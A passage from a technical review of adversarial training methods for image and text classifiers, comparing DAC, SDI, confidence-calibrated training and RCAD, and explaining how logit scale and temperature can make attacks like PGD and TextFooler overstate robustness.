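For that comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training. They replaced logit variance in DAC with confidence or entropy and measured robust accuracy on the test images. They do not name the attack, but the results for variance are identical to those they report elsewhere for 20-step PGD. The first row below, without DAC, comes from their main experiments.

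| Measure used in DAC | Last model | Gain | Best model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary adversarial training) | 41.51% | – | 49.23% | – |
| Softmax confidence | 44.40% | 2.89 | 51.14% | 1.91 |
| Predictive entropy | 44.27% | 2.76 | 51.00% | 1.77 |
| Logit variance | 45.55% | 4.04 | 52.20% | 2.97 |

All three measures helped. Training on confidence or entropy gave between 60% and 72% of the gain from training on logit variance. Most of the benefit therefore does not depend on choosing variance, so the results support making predictions less concentrated during training more than they support using logit variance in particular.

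Variance leads confidence by 1.15 points in the last model and 1.06 in the best, or a little over 100 of the 10,000 test images. Confidence leads entropy by 13 or 14 images, too few to rank the two.

The comparison has no error bars, so it is hard to tell how much of logit variance's lead is due to chance. The paper's only error bars come from experiments that combine adversarial training with weight perturbation or consistency regularisation, where they are about 0.3 points under 100-step PGD. If these are standard deviations and results in the comparison vary as much, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.4 points. Logit variance leads by more than twice that, so its lead is probably real. But weight perturbation and consistency regularisation reduce robust overfitting, and results may vary more without them.

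Another experiment suggests the variation may be larger. Zhang and colleagues again used the smaller network on CIFAR-10, applying DAC with variance from the start of training, from epoch 101 or from epoch 151.

| Start of DAC | Last model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 1 | 45.55% | 52.20% |
| Epoch 101 | 45.84% | 50.49% |
| Epoch 151 | 45.68% | 49.85% |

Until epoch 151, the third run is ordinary adversarial training, which usually reaches its highest robust accuracy soon after epoch 100. The run's best model should therefore be about as good as the best model trained without DAC, which scored 49.23%, but it scored 0.62 points higher. Either the late certainty steps raised the network's robust accuracy above its earlier peak, or two runs of the same method can differ by 0.62 points, which is more than half of variance's lead over confidence.

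The starting epoch affected the best model more than the choice of measure did. Delaying DAC to epoch 101 lowered the best model's score by 1.71 points, while replacing variance with confidence lowered it by 1.06. The strength of the training attack had a similar effect. Raising the attack's limit from 8/255 to 12/255, while still testing at 8/255, improved DAC's last model by 2.41 points and its best model by 1.12. A fair comparison of the three versions therefore requires the same starting epoch and training attack, but the paper does not describe their settings separately.

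### What the comparison leaves open

The table covers one network, one dataset and one attack. Zhang and colleagues report similar trends in other settings but do not show those results. There are no AutoAttack figures for confidence or entropy. Part of DAC's gain under PGD disappears under AutoAttack, so variance may not keep its full lead over the other two measures under that attack. It might lose more than they do if lowering variance interferes more with PGD.

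The paper also gives no formula for the confidence and entropy versions. The entropy version presumably moves the weights to raise entropy. The confidence version is more ambiguous because "confidence" could mean the largest predicted probability or the probability of the true class, and lowering one has the opposite effect to lowering the other when an attack has succeeded. Suppose a network gives an attacked image of a cat a probability of 0.67 for "dog" and 0.24 for "cat". Lowering the largest probability, "dog", would help the network correct its mistake, while lowering the probability of the true class, "cat", would make the mistake worse.

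The most serious omission is how the step size $\lambda$ was chosen for each measure. The three measures have different scales, so the same $\lambda$ can give very different steps. When the top logit exceeds nine equal others by 5, a small change in it changes the variance about 17 times as much as the confidence and more than three times as much as the entropy.

The result depends heavily on the step size, $\lambda$. In the previous section's experiment, a single epoch of DAC with variance helped more as $\lambda$ grew to about 1.3, and less beyond that. If the researchers tuned $\lambda$ for variance and used the same value for confidence and entropy, the steps for those two measures may have been much too small, in which case their gains would understate how much they can help. If the researchers tuned $\lambda$ separately for each measure, the comparison is much fairer. They do not report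 which they did, but they have released their code, which should make the comparison easier to repeat.

### Why variance might work better

Zhang and colleagues did not test why variance gave the best results. One possible explanation is that the gradients of confidence and entropy vanish when the network is very confident, while the gradient of variance does not. If DAC works by making the network less certain about examples it has already fitted, confidence and entropy would have the least effect on those examples.

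The results give this explanation little support. The logits on training images grow late in ordinary adversarial training, so vanishing gradients should handicap confidence more in the last model than in the best one. But confidence achieved 72% of variance's gain in the last model and only 64% in the best. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because DAC limits the growth of the logits. The researchers found that it considerably reduced the difference in adversarial certainty between the best and last models.

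The measures may also differ in how they change the lower logits. Suppose an attacked image of a cat has logits of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for frog. For each measure, we change the logits slightly in the direction that most reduces certainty by that measure, scaled so that the dog logit falls by 0.1.

| Measure | Dog | Cat | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | −0.10 | +0.07 | +0.03 |
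| Higher entropy | −0.10 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Lower variance | −0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |

The variance step moves every logit towards the mean by the same proportion, just as a higher temperature would. It makes the network less certain but preserves the order and relative spacing of the classes. The other two steps change the relative spacing. This could matter because Seguin and colleagues found that much of what a student learns about robustness comes from the arrangement of the lower logits. However, DAC changes weights that all images share, so it can only approximate these changes for any one image.

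A modified version of confidence could test the vanishing-gradient explanation. With $c$ for the confidence and $\hat{y}$ for the predicted class, its log-odds are

$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = z_{\hat{y}} - \ln\sum_{j\neq\hat{y}} e^{z_j}.$$

Log-odds rank predictions in the same order as confidence, but their gradient with respect to the top logit is always 1, however confident the network is. One could run DAC with confidence, log-odds and variance, tune $\lambda$ for each on held-out images, repeat every run with several random starting weights and measure robust accuracy under AutoAttack. If log-odds did as well as variance and clearly better than confidence, the vanishing gradient of confidence would be a good explanation for the advantage of variance. If log-odds did no better than confidence, that advantage would have to come from something else, such as the effect of variance on the lower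 logits.

A second control would test whether only the size of the logits matters. It would replace the certainty step with multiplying the weights and biases of the network's last layer by a number slightly below one before each training update. This lowers the logit variance on every image without changing any prediction. If it improved robustness as much as DAC does, computing a certainty gradient would be unnecessary.

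### A cheaper version

DAC takes a lot of compute because it attacks every batch twice. With ten-step PGD, each attack takes ten forward-backward passes, and each weight update takes one more. DAC therefore takes 22 passes per batch, compared with 11 for ordinary adversarial training.

Zhang and colleagues propose a cheaper version, DAC_Reg, which adds logit variance to the training loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{rob}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{AC}(\theta),$$

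where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. It needs only one attack and one update per batch. An epoch takes 80 seconds instead of DAC's 143, which over 200 epochs reduces the training time from about 7.9 hours to 4.4.

The table compares the two versions when added to ordinary adversarial training. Each cell gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, in percent, for the last model and then the best.

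| Dataset and network | Without DAC | DAC | DAC_Reg |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, PreActResNet-18 | 39.52 / 46.02 | 40.68 / 48.23 | 41.10 / 47.39 |
| SVHN, WideResNet-34 | 41.71 / 49.50 | 42.33 / 50.42 | 42.46 / 49.95 |
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 39.66 / 45.71 | 42.78 / 48.20 | 42.41 / 47.02 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34 | 45.84 / 51.94 | 49.75 / 53.33 | 44.24 / 44.99 |
| CIFAR-100, PreActResNet-18 | 18.52 / 23.45 | 19.09 / 23.95 | 19.29 / 23.40 |
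| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34 | 22.76 / 25.46 | 23.66 / 27.08 | 22.68 / 26.71 |

DAC_Reg improved 19 of 24 results, counting the experiments with TRADES and MART on the smaller network. For PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it achieved 88% of DAC's gain in the last model and 53% in the best. The second attack may account for the rest of DAC's gain, since the two methods are otherwise similar, but the strength of the penalty may also have differed.

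With WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, however, DAC_Reg lowered the best model's robust accuracy from 51.94% to 44.99% and its accuracy on unaltered images from 85.9% to 76.9%. The last model lost only 1.6 points of robust accuracy and 0.8 points on unaltered images. The best model's much lower accuracy on unaltered images suggests that that model was saved early in training and that robustness hardly improved afterwards.

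This network's best and last models differ by only 0.75 points, so by the usual measure it has almost no robust overfitting. Without DAC the difference is 6.10 points, yet both models trained without it are more robust. A small difference alone does not show that a method works. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that adding certainty to the loss needs further work to make training stable. The same penalty helped the smaller network on the same images, so the ranking of variance, confidence and entropy on PreActResNet-18 may not hold for larger networks.

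## When measured overconfidence and robustness come apart

DAC lowers logit variance on adversarial examples and usually raises robust accuracy, but the two do not have to change together. Some training methods reward more concentrated predictions and still improve robustness, while others lower confidence without helping the network choose the right class. The size of the logits can also make attacks fail, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

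### Rewarding a larger lead for the true class

The method in *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, SDI for short, looks like the opposite of DAC. It adds a term to adversarial training that rewards the network for giving the true class a much higher probability than the other classes. For an attacked image with true class $y$, the measure is

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - p_y)^2}.$$

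A standard deviation uses distances from the mean, but this formula uses distances from the true class's probability. $M$ is 0 when all classes have the same probability and 1 when the true class has all of it. Expanding the square gives

$$M^2 = \frac{K}{K-1}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p) + \left(p_y - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^2\right],$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the probabilities across classes. If the network is right, raising $M$ therefore means making the probabilities more concentrated, moving the true class's probability further above $1/K$, or both.

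$M$ can rise as the network becomes more confident in a wrong class. For an attacked picture of a cat, probabilities of 0.67 for dog, 0.24 for cat and 0.09 for frog give an $M$ of 0.32. If the attack continues until "dog" has a probability of 0.98, $M$ rises to 0.69. SDI therefore leaves out every misclassified image. For the others, it subtracts $\beta M$ from the cross-entropy loss, with $\beta = 3$ in the main experiments.

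The researchers added SDI to ordinary adversarial training and to TRADES. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for ordinary adversarial training without and with SDI, in that order. The C&W column uses 20 steps of PGD on the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares the true class's logit with the largest other logit.

| Dataset and network | PGD, 20 steps | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | 52.78 / 53.43 | 51.80 / 53.71 | 47.95 / 49.56 |
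| CIFAR-10, wide, 34 layers | 56.32 / 56.78 | 54.95 / 57.49 | 51.92 / 53.57 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 (an older design) | 49.56 / 49.67 | 46.98 / 50.12 | 43.23 / 45.95 |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | 28.18 / 30.78 | 25.64 / 29.37 | 24.07 / 26.38 |
| SVHN, 18 layers | 55.67 / 58.10 | 52.92 / 58.15 | 45.95 / 47.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 18 layers | 23.96 / 24.79 | 21.85 / 23.16 | 17.91 / 20.01 |

SDI improved robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.1 to 2.9 percentage points in all 12 comparisons, including those with TRADES. These are averages over three runs with standard deviations of about 0.1 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With ordinary adversarial training, changes in accuracy on unaltered images ranged from a 0.5-point drop to a 1.4-point gain.

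The gains under C&W are less reliable. On SVHN, SDI added 5.2 points under C&W but only 1.2 under AutoAttack. On the wide CIFAR-10 network, raising $\beta$ from 3 to 5 increased accuracy under C&W from 57.5% to 57.8% but reduced it under AutoAttack from 53.6% to 52.7%. A heavier weight on SDI evidently makes the network harder for this version of C&W to attack without making it more robust.

The researchers argue that SDI does not hide gradients, because an attack that lowers $M$ works almost as well as one that raises the cross-entropy loss. An adversarially trained network had 54.0% accuracy under the first attack, compared with 52.8% under ordinary PGD. But they ran this test on networks trained without SDI, so it shows only that $M$ has useful gradients in those networks. Better evidence comes from SPSA, an attack that uses only the network's outputs. SDI raised the wide network's accuracy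 under SPSA from 61.1% to 62.5%.

### Does SDI contradict DAC?

SDI may not contradict the idea that concentrated predictions on training examples harm robustness, because it differs from DAC's certainty step in two ways. SDI uses the true label and ignores misclassified images, while DAC's certainty step lowers logit variance on every attacked image, correctly classified or not. SDI also acts on probabilities, so it has little effect on predictions that are already very confident. If the true class has a probability of 0.99 and nine others share the rest equally, $M$ is already 0.989.

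The two methods may even have a similar effect on which images the network learns from. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability $c$, the highest of any class, and the other classes share the rest equally. The derivative of the SDI training loss with respect to the true class's logit is then

$$-(1-c)\left(1 + \frac{\beta K}{K-1}\,c\right).$$

The second bracket would be 1 without SDI. With SDI, ten classes and $\beta = 3$, it is 2.7 at a probability of 0.50, 4.0 at 0.90 and 4.3 at 0.99. SDI gives correctly classified images up to about four times their usual influence on the weights, but does not change the influence of misclassified ones.

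DAC can also make the network less certain about images it has already learned, which gives them more influence on the next update. Both methods might therefore reduce the memorisation of hard images that Lee and colleagues link to robust overfitting. Neither paper tests this explanation.

The SDI paper does not report confidence, entropy or logit variance for its trained networks. Their predictions could be more concentrated for easy images and less concentrated for hard ones, so the average concentration might rise or fall. The networks were also trained for 110 epochs, compared with 200 for Zhang and colleagues', which gave robust overfitting less time to develop. The results show that rewarding concentrated predictions can improve robustness if the reward applies only to correct ones, but not that higher logit variance across all adversarial examples would be harmless.

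### Low confidence as a reason to reject an image

A network can also have low confidence on adversarial examples without classifying them any better. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) trains networks to be uncertain about attacked images. The user can then reject any image on which confidence is below a threshold.

Half the images in each training batch are unaltered and keep their ordinary labels. The attack on the other half looks for the change that gives any wrong class the highest possible confidence. The target for an attacked image is a mixture of its true label and equal probabilities for all classes:

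$$\tilde{y} = \lambda\,e_y + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\right)\right)^{\rho}.$$

Here $e_y$ gives the true class a probability of one, $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation limit. Stutz, Hein and Schiele set $\rho$ to 10, so the true class's target probability falls quickly as the change grows. With ten classes, it is 0.41 when the change is one tenth of the limit, 0.101 at half the limit and 0.10 at the limit.

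They hypothesise that ordinary adversarial training fails against new kinds of attack because it trains the network to be highly confident throughout the region around each training image. The network can sensibly extend equal probabilities beyond that region, but not high confidence. Ordinary adversarial training can also cause errors on unaltered images. Suppose, as a small theoretical example, that there are only two possible images, one from each class, and an attacker can turn either into the other. If 70% of the data are copies of the first image, the best that ordinary adversarial training can do is give both images the first one's label, which is wrong 30% of the time. The new method can classify both unaltered images correctly, because it does not require an image altered as much as the limit allows to keep its original label.

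To test the method, Stutz and colleagues chose the threshold so that at least 99% of correctly classified, unaltered held-out images would pass. They counted errors only among images that could pass the threshold, before or after an attack. The table compares the percentage error rates of their method with those of adversarial training on the same half-and-half batches, using a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10.

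| Test | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images, no rejection | 16.6 | 10.1 |
| Attack used in training (limit 0.03), no rejection | 61.3 | 95.0 |
| Unaltered images, with rejection | 15.5 | 6.7 |
| Limit 0.03, with rejection | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| Limit 0.06, with rejection | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Euclidean size of the change at most 2, with rejection | 98.4 | 52.2 |
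| Any change to a three-pixel border, with rejection | 78.7 | 66.1 |

The second row shows that a network can have low confidence on attacked images and still misclassify them. When no inputs are rejected, the confidence-calibrated network is wrong on 95% of attacked images, almost as many as a standard model. Histograms of its confidence show that nearly all attacks changed the predicted label but only some produced high confidence. Fewer attacks succeeded against the adversarially trained network, but it was generally confident in its errors.

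Rejecting low-confidence inputs makes the confidence-calibrated network much more useful. On CIFAR-10 it is slightly worse than ordinary adversarial training against the attack used in training, but far better against attacks that limit the Euclidean size of the change. On SVHN it is also better against the training attack, with an error of 39.1% compared with 56.0% for ordinary adversarial training. These results support using low confidence to catch errors, but they don't show that the network makes fewer of them.

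The confidence-calibrated network would look excellent if judged by adversarial certainty. Its training target at the full perturbation limit is equal probabilities for all classes, which it can match only with equal logits, giving a logit variance of zero. This shows that a network can have low certainty on adversarial examples and almost no robust accuracy. It does not refute DAC, which still trains on the true label after lowering certainty.

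The attack also has a large effect on the result, and which attack is stronger depends on whether the network can reject low-confidence predictions. On MNIST, PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss made the confidence-calibrated network misclassify every image, but only 0.2% of the predictions that passed the threshold were wrong. An attack designed to find confident errors made the network misclassify only 45.9% of images, but raised the error after rejection to 7.1%.

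Finding confident errors also took a lot of computation. On SVHN, the confidence-calibrated network's error after rejection was 5.0% with 200 steps of the confidence-seeking attack and 22.8% with 1,000 steps. Combining seven kinds of attack with many restarts raised it to 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the corresponding errors were 46.2%, 49.9% and 56.0%. The confidence-calibrated network's apparent robustness depends much more on how hard the attacker searches, so even 39.1% may be too low.

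### Raising entropy far from the training images

Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Unlearning*, also train networks to be uncertain along adversarial directions, but their main aim is better accuracy on unaltered images. Their method, RCAD, takes one step from each training image in the direction that raises the loss:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \alpha\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y).$$

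The step is about ten times the usual size for adversarial examples, so the new image no longer resembles the original. RCAD then minimises the ordinary loss on $x$ minus a multiple of the entropy on $\tilde{x}$. It does not train the network to give $\tilde{x}$ its original label, and it does not reject images at test time.

RCAD improved accuracy on unaltered images in 22 of 24 comparisons across six image datasets, typically by one to three percentage points. The gains were largest when there were few training images. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a large step exaggerates features that happen to match the labels in a small training set but do not generalise. Raising entropy on the exaggerated image makes the network stop relying on those features.

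The step size matters because a slightly altered image still contains the features that identify its class. In a simulation with one useful feature, eight noisy ones and 20 training examples, an ordinary linear classifier reached a test accuracy of about 70%. RCAD with a step of 0.7 raised this to 100%. With a step of 0.01, RCAD made the classifier rely more on the noisy features, because raising the entropy also penalized reliance on the useful feature.

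This is a risk for any method that raises entropy on ordinary adversarial examples. DAC and entropy minimisation for prediction sets both also apply a true-label loss to the same images, which should counteract it. RCAD has no such loss on its altered images, and its gains on unaltered images don't show that higher entropy at 8/255 makes a network more robust.

### How the size of the logits misleads an attack

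Changing the temperature does not change a classifier's predictions, so it cannot make the classifier more robust, but it can make an attack less effective. PGD pushes each wrong class's logit up in proportion to that class's probability, and scaling the logits changes those proportions. The table shows the effect of multiplying the cat picture's logits of 2, 1 and 0 by different factors.

| Factor | Confidence in "cat" | Upward push on dog | Upward push on frog | Dog's share of the push |
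|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.000000002 | over 99.99% |
| 200 | 1 (rounded) | 0 (rounded) | 0 (rounded) | undefined |

With very small logits, the attack pushes up both wrong classes about equally, although "dog" is much closer to overtaking "cat". With ten classes, the push would be spread across nine wrong classes. This can make the attack less efficient even though the gradient is not zero.

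With moderately large logits, PGD concentrates on the highest-scoring wrong class. The gradient is tiny, but PGD uses only its sign, so a small gradient does not by itself slow the attack. PGD fails when the gradient rounds to zero in floating-point arithmetic, as Croce and Hein found in a published CIFAR-10 model. Attacks that compare small changes in probability can fail at much smaller logits because they don't use the gradient's sign.

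### Text classifiers that only looked robust

Many attacks on text classifiers replace words or characters and compare how much each replacement changes the output probabilities. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) shows that both very high and very low confidence can mislead such attacks.

Most of their reported experiments used DeBERTa, a language model they trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They made two versions of it by changing only the temperature. Average confidence on unaltered reviews was 99.98% in one version and 50.00007% in the other, barely above the minimum for two classes. Both versions gave the same answers as the original, with an accuracy of 89.0% on unaltered reviews.

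They then let the attacker correct the temperature on a copy of the model, either by calibrating it on unaltered held-out reviews or by searching for the temperature that made an attack most effective. The attacker created adversarial reviews with the corrected copy and used them on the uncorrected model. The table gives the model's accuracy (%) under two attacks that replace words (TextFooler and PWWS) and one that changes characters (DeepWordBug).

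| Model and correction | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.82 | 20.42 | 20.11 |
| Overconfident, no correction | 54.35 | 59.29 | 65.60 |
| Overconfident, calibrated | 17.82 | 20.45 | 21.64 |
| Underconfident, no correction | 20.98 | 25.17 | 32.18 |
| Underconfident, calibrated | 21.89 | 27.58 | 31.52 |
| Underconfident, best temperature for the attack | 17.82 | 20.86 | 21.98 |

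The overconfident model appeared about three times as robust as the original, but calibration removed almost all the difference. The underconfident model had a much smaller apparent gain, which calibration did not remove. Raina and colleagues suggest that the calibration procedure is worse at finding the right temperature when that temperature is between 0 and 1. Searching directly for the attack's best temperature removed nearly all the gain.

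The underconfident model's outputs show why the attacks had trouble. Its average confidence was 50.00007% on unaltered reviews and 50.00004% on adversarial ones. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gap between these values is only about five times the smallest possible step. An attack that has to choose between words based on such small differences will often choose wrongly because of rounding.

Extreme confidence can also arise by accident. Some adversarial training methods rescale the gradient to a fixed length during training, and Raina and colleagues found that this made the model almost 100% confident. Adding the rescaling to PGD training raised accuracy under TextFooler from 19.9% to 58.0%. After calibration, accuracy was 17.7%, slightly worse than without the rescaling, so the apparent gain in robustness came from the change in confidence.

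These experiments used text. The size of the effect may differ for images, where PGD follows the sign of a gradient instead of comparing probabilities, but Croce and Hein's result shows that the basic problem is not limited to text.

### Large logits with real robustness

Raina and colleagues also found that large logits can accompany a genuine improvement. They trained the review classifier with a temperature of 200. To reach the same probabilities as usual, the network needs logits 200 times as large, which makes the logit variance 40,000 times as large.

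After calibration, this raised accuracy from 18.8% to 26.8% under TextFooler, from 21.4% to 31.5% under PWWS, and from 21.1% to 35.2% under DeepWordBug. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point. The same temperature also improved four existing adversarial training methods, though one did slightly worse against the attack it had trained on.

The researchers suggest that larger gaps between the logits make the predicted class harder to change. This explanation is incomplete, because multiplying all the logits by 200 also multiplies any attack's effect on them by 200. The high temperature must also have changed what the network learned. Someone comparing raw logit variance would wrongly conclude that the more robust network had the bigger problem.

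### Logit squeezing and label smoothing

Several defences for image classifiers are designed to keep the logits small. Logit squeezing adds a penalty on the norm of the logit vector to the training loss. This penalty is almost the same as the logit-variance penalty in DAC_Reg, but it also discourages a large mean logit.

Label smoothing changes the training labels instead. With a smoothing value of $s$, the target probability is $1-s$ for the true class and $s/(K-1)$ for each of the others. As with distillation, the loss is then lowest when the true-class logit exceeds the others by a finite amount, so minimizing the loss no longer requires the logits to grow without limit.

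Both methods can make a network less overconfident, and early studies reported that they also made it more robust. But the critics mentioned earlier suspect that the methods mostly hide gradients an attack could use. Smaller logits could hide them by spreading the attack's upward push over more wrong classes. For example, halving the cat picture's logits reduces dog's share of that push from 73% to 62%.

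Smaller logits can also accompany a real gain in robustness. For example, DAC_Reg improved most results under AutoAttack. A penalty on the logits can change what a network learns as well as the size of its outputs, and telling the two effects apart requires a suitable attack.

### Attack losses that ignore scale

An attacker can avoid the problem by using the logits directly. The C&W loss is the largest wrong logit minus the true class's logit. Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the length of this loss's gradient but not its direction, so PGD takes the same steps. The gradient also does not vanish when the softmax confidence rounds to one.

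AutoAttack uses a similar loss, which Croce and Hein call the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{j\neq y} z_j}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third largest logits. For the cat picture this is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0), or −0.5. Multiplying the logits by 200, or adding 10 to each, leaves it at −0.5. If the attack swaps the cat and dog logits, the loss rises to 0.5. The formula needs at least three classes, so it would not work for the film reviews, but an attacker could use the difference between the two logits there.

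A scale-free loss removes only one of the reasons an attack can overestimate robustness. SDI's gains were often larger under C&W than under AutoAttack, even though the C&W loss does not depend on scale. The confidence-calibrated networks were hard to attack for another reason, since their confidence changes sharply near each image. AutoAttack is a better test than a single scale-free loss because it combines several losses and search methods.

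### Checking a low reading

A new training method may lower confidence or logit variance on adversarial examples, or raise entropy. The most important check is then robust accuracy, with no option to reject images, under AutoAttack or another attack that does not depend on logit scale. A confidence-calibrated network would fail this check despite its low confidence. It also helps to compare the gain in robust accuracy under such an attack with the gain under ordinary PGD. For example, DAC's large PGD gain for the wide network on SVHN almost disappeared under AutoAttack.

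The next check is whether the reading stays low after correcting each network's temperature. Suppose two networks have logit variances of 4 and 1, and calibration gives them temperatures of 1.6 and 0.8. Dividing each variance by the square of its temperature gives 1.56 for both, so the original difference came only from the scale of their logits. One should also repeat the attack at the corrected temperature, because the original temperature may have misdirected the search for adversarial examples.

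Unaltered held-out images are the safest choice for this calibration. If a network misclassifies most attacked images, calibrating on those would push its probabilities closer to equal and hide the differences being measured. But a single temperature removes only the scale that all images share, so it would not correct a network that is confident on unaltered images and uncertain on attacked ones.

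Average confidence needs to be measured separately for right and wrong predictions. Suppose a network has an average confidence of 0.80 when right and 0.60 when wrong. If its robust accuracy rises from 45% to 60%, its overall average confidence rises from 0.69 to 0.72, although it has become no more confident in either group. A fall in the overall average is also ambiguous, because it could come from lower confidence in wrong predictions, which makes errors easier to catch, or in right ones, which may cause a user to reject good answers.
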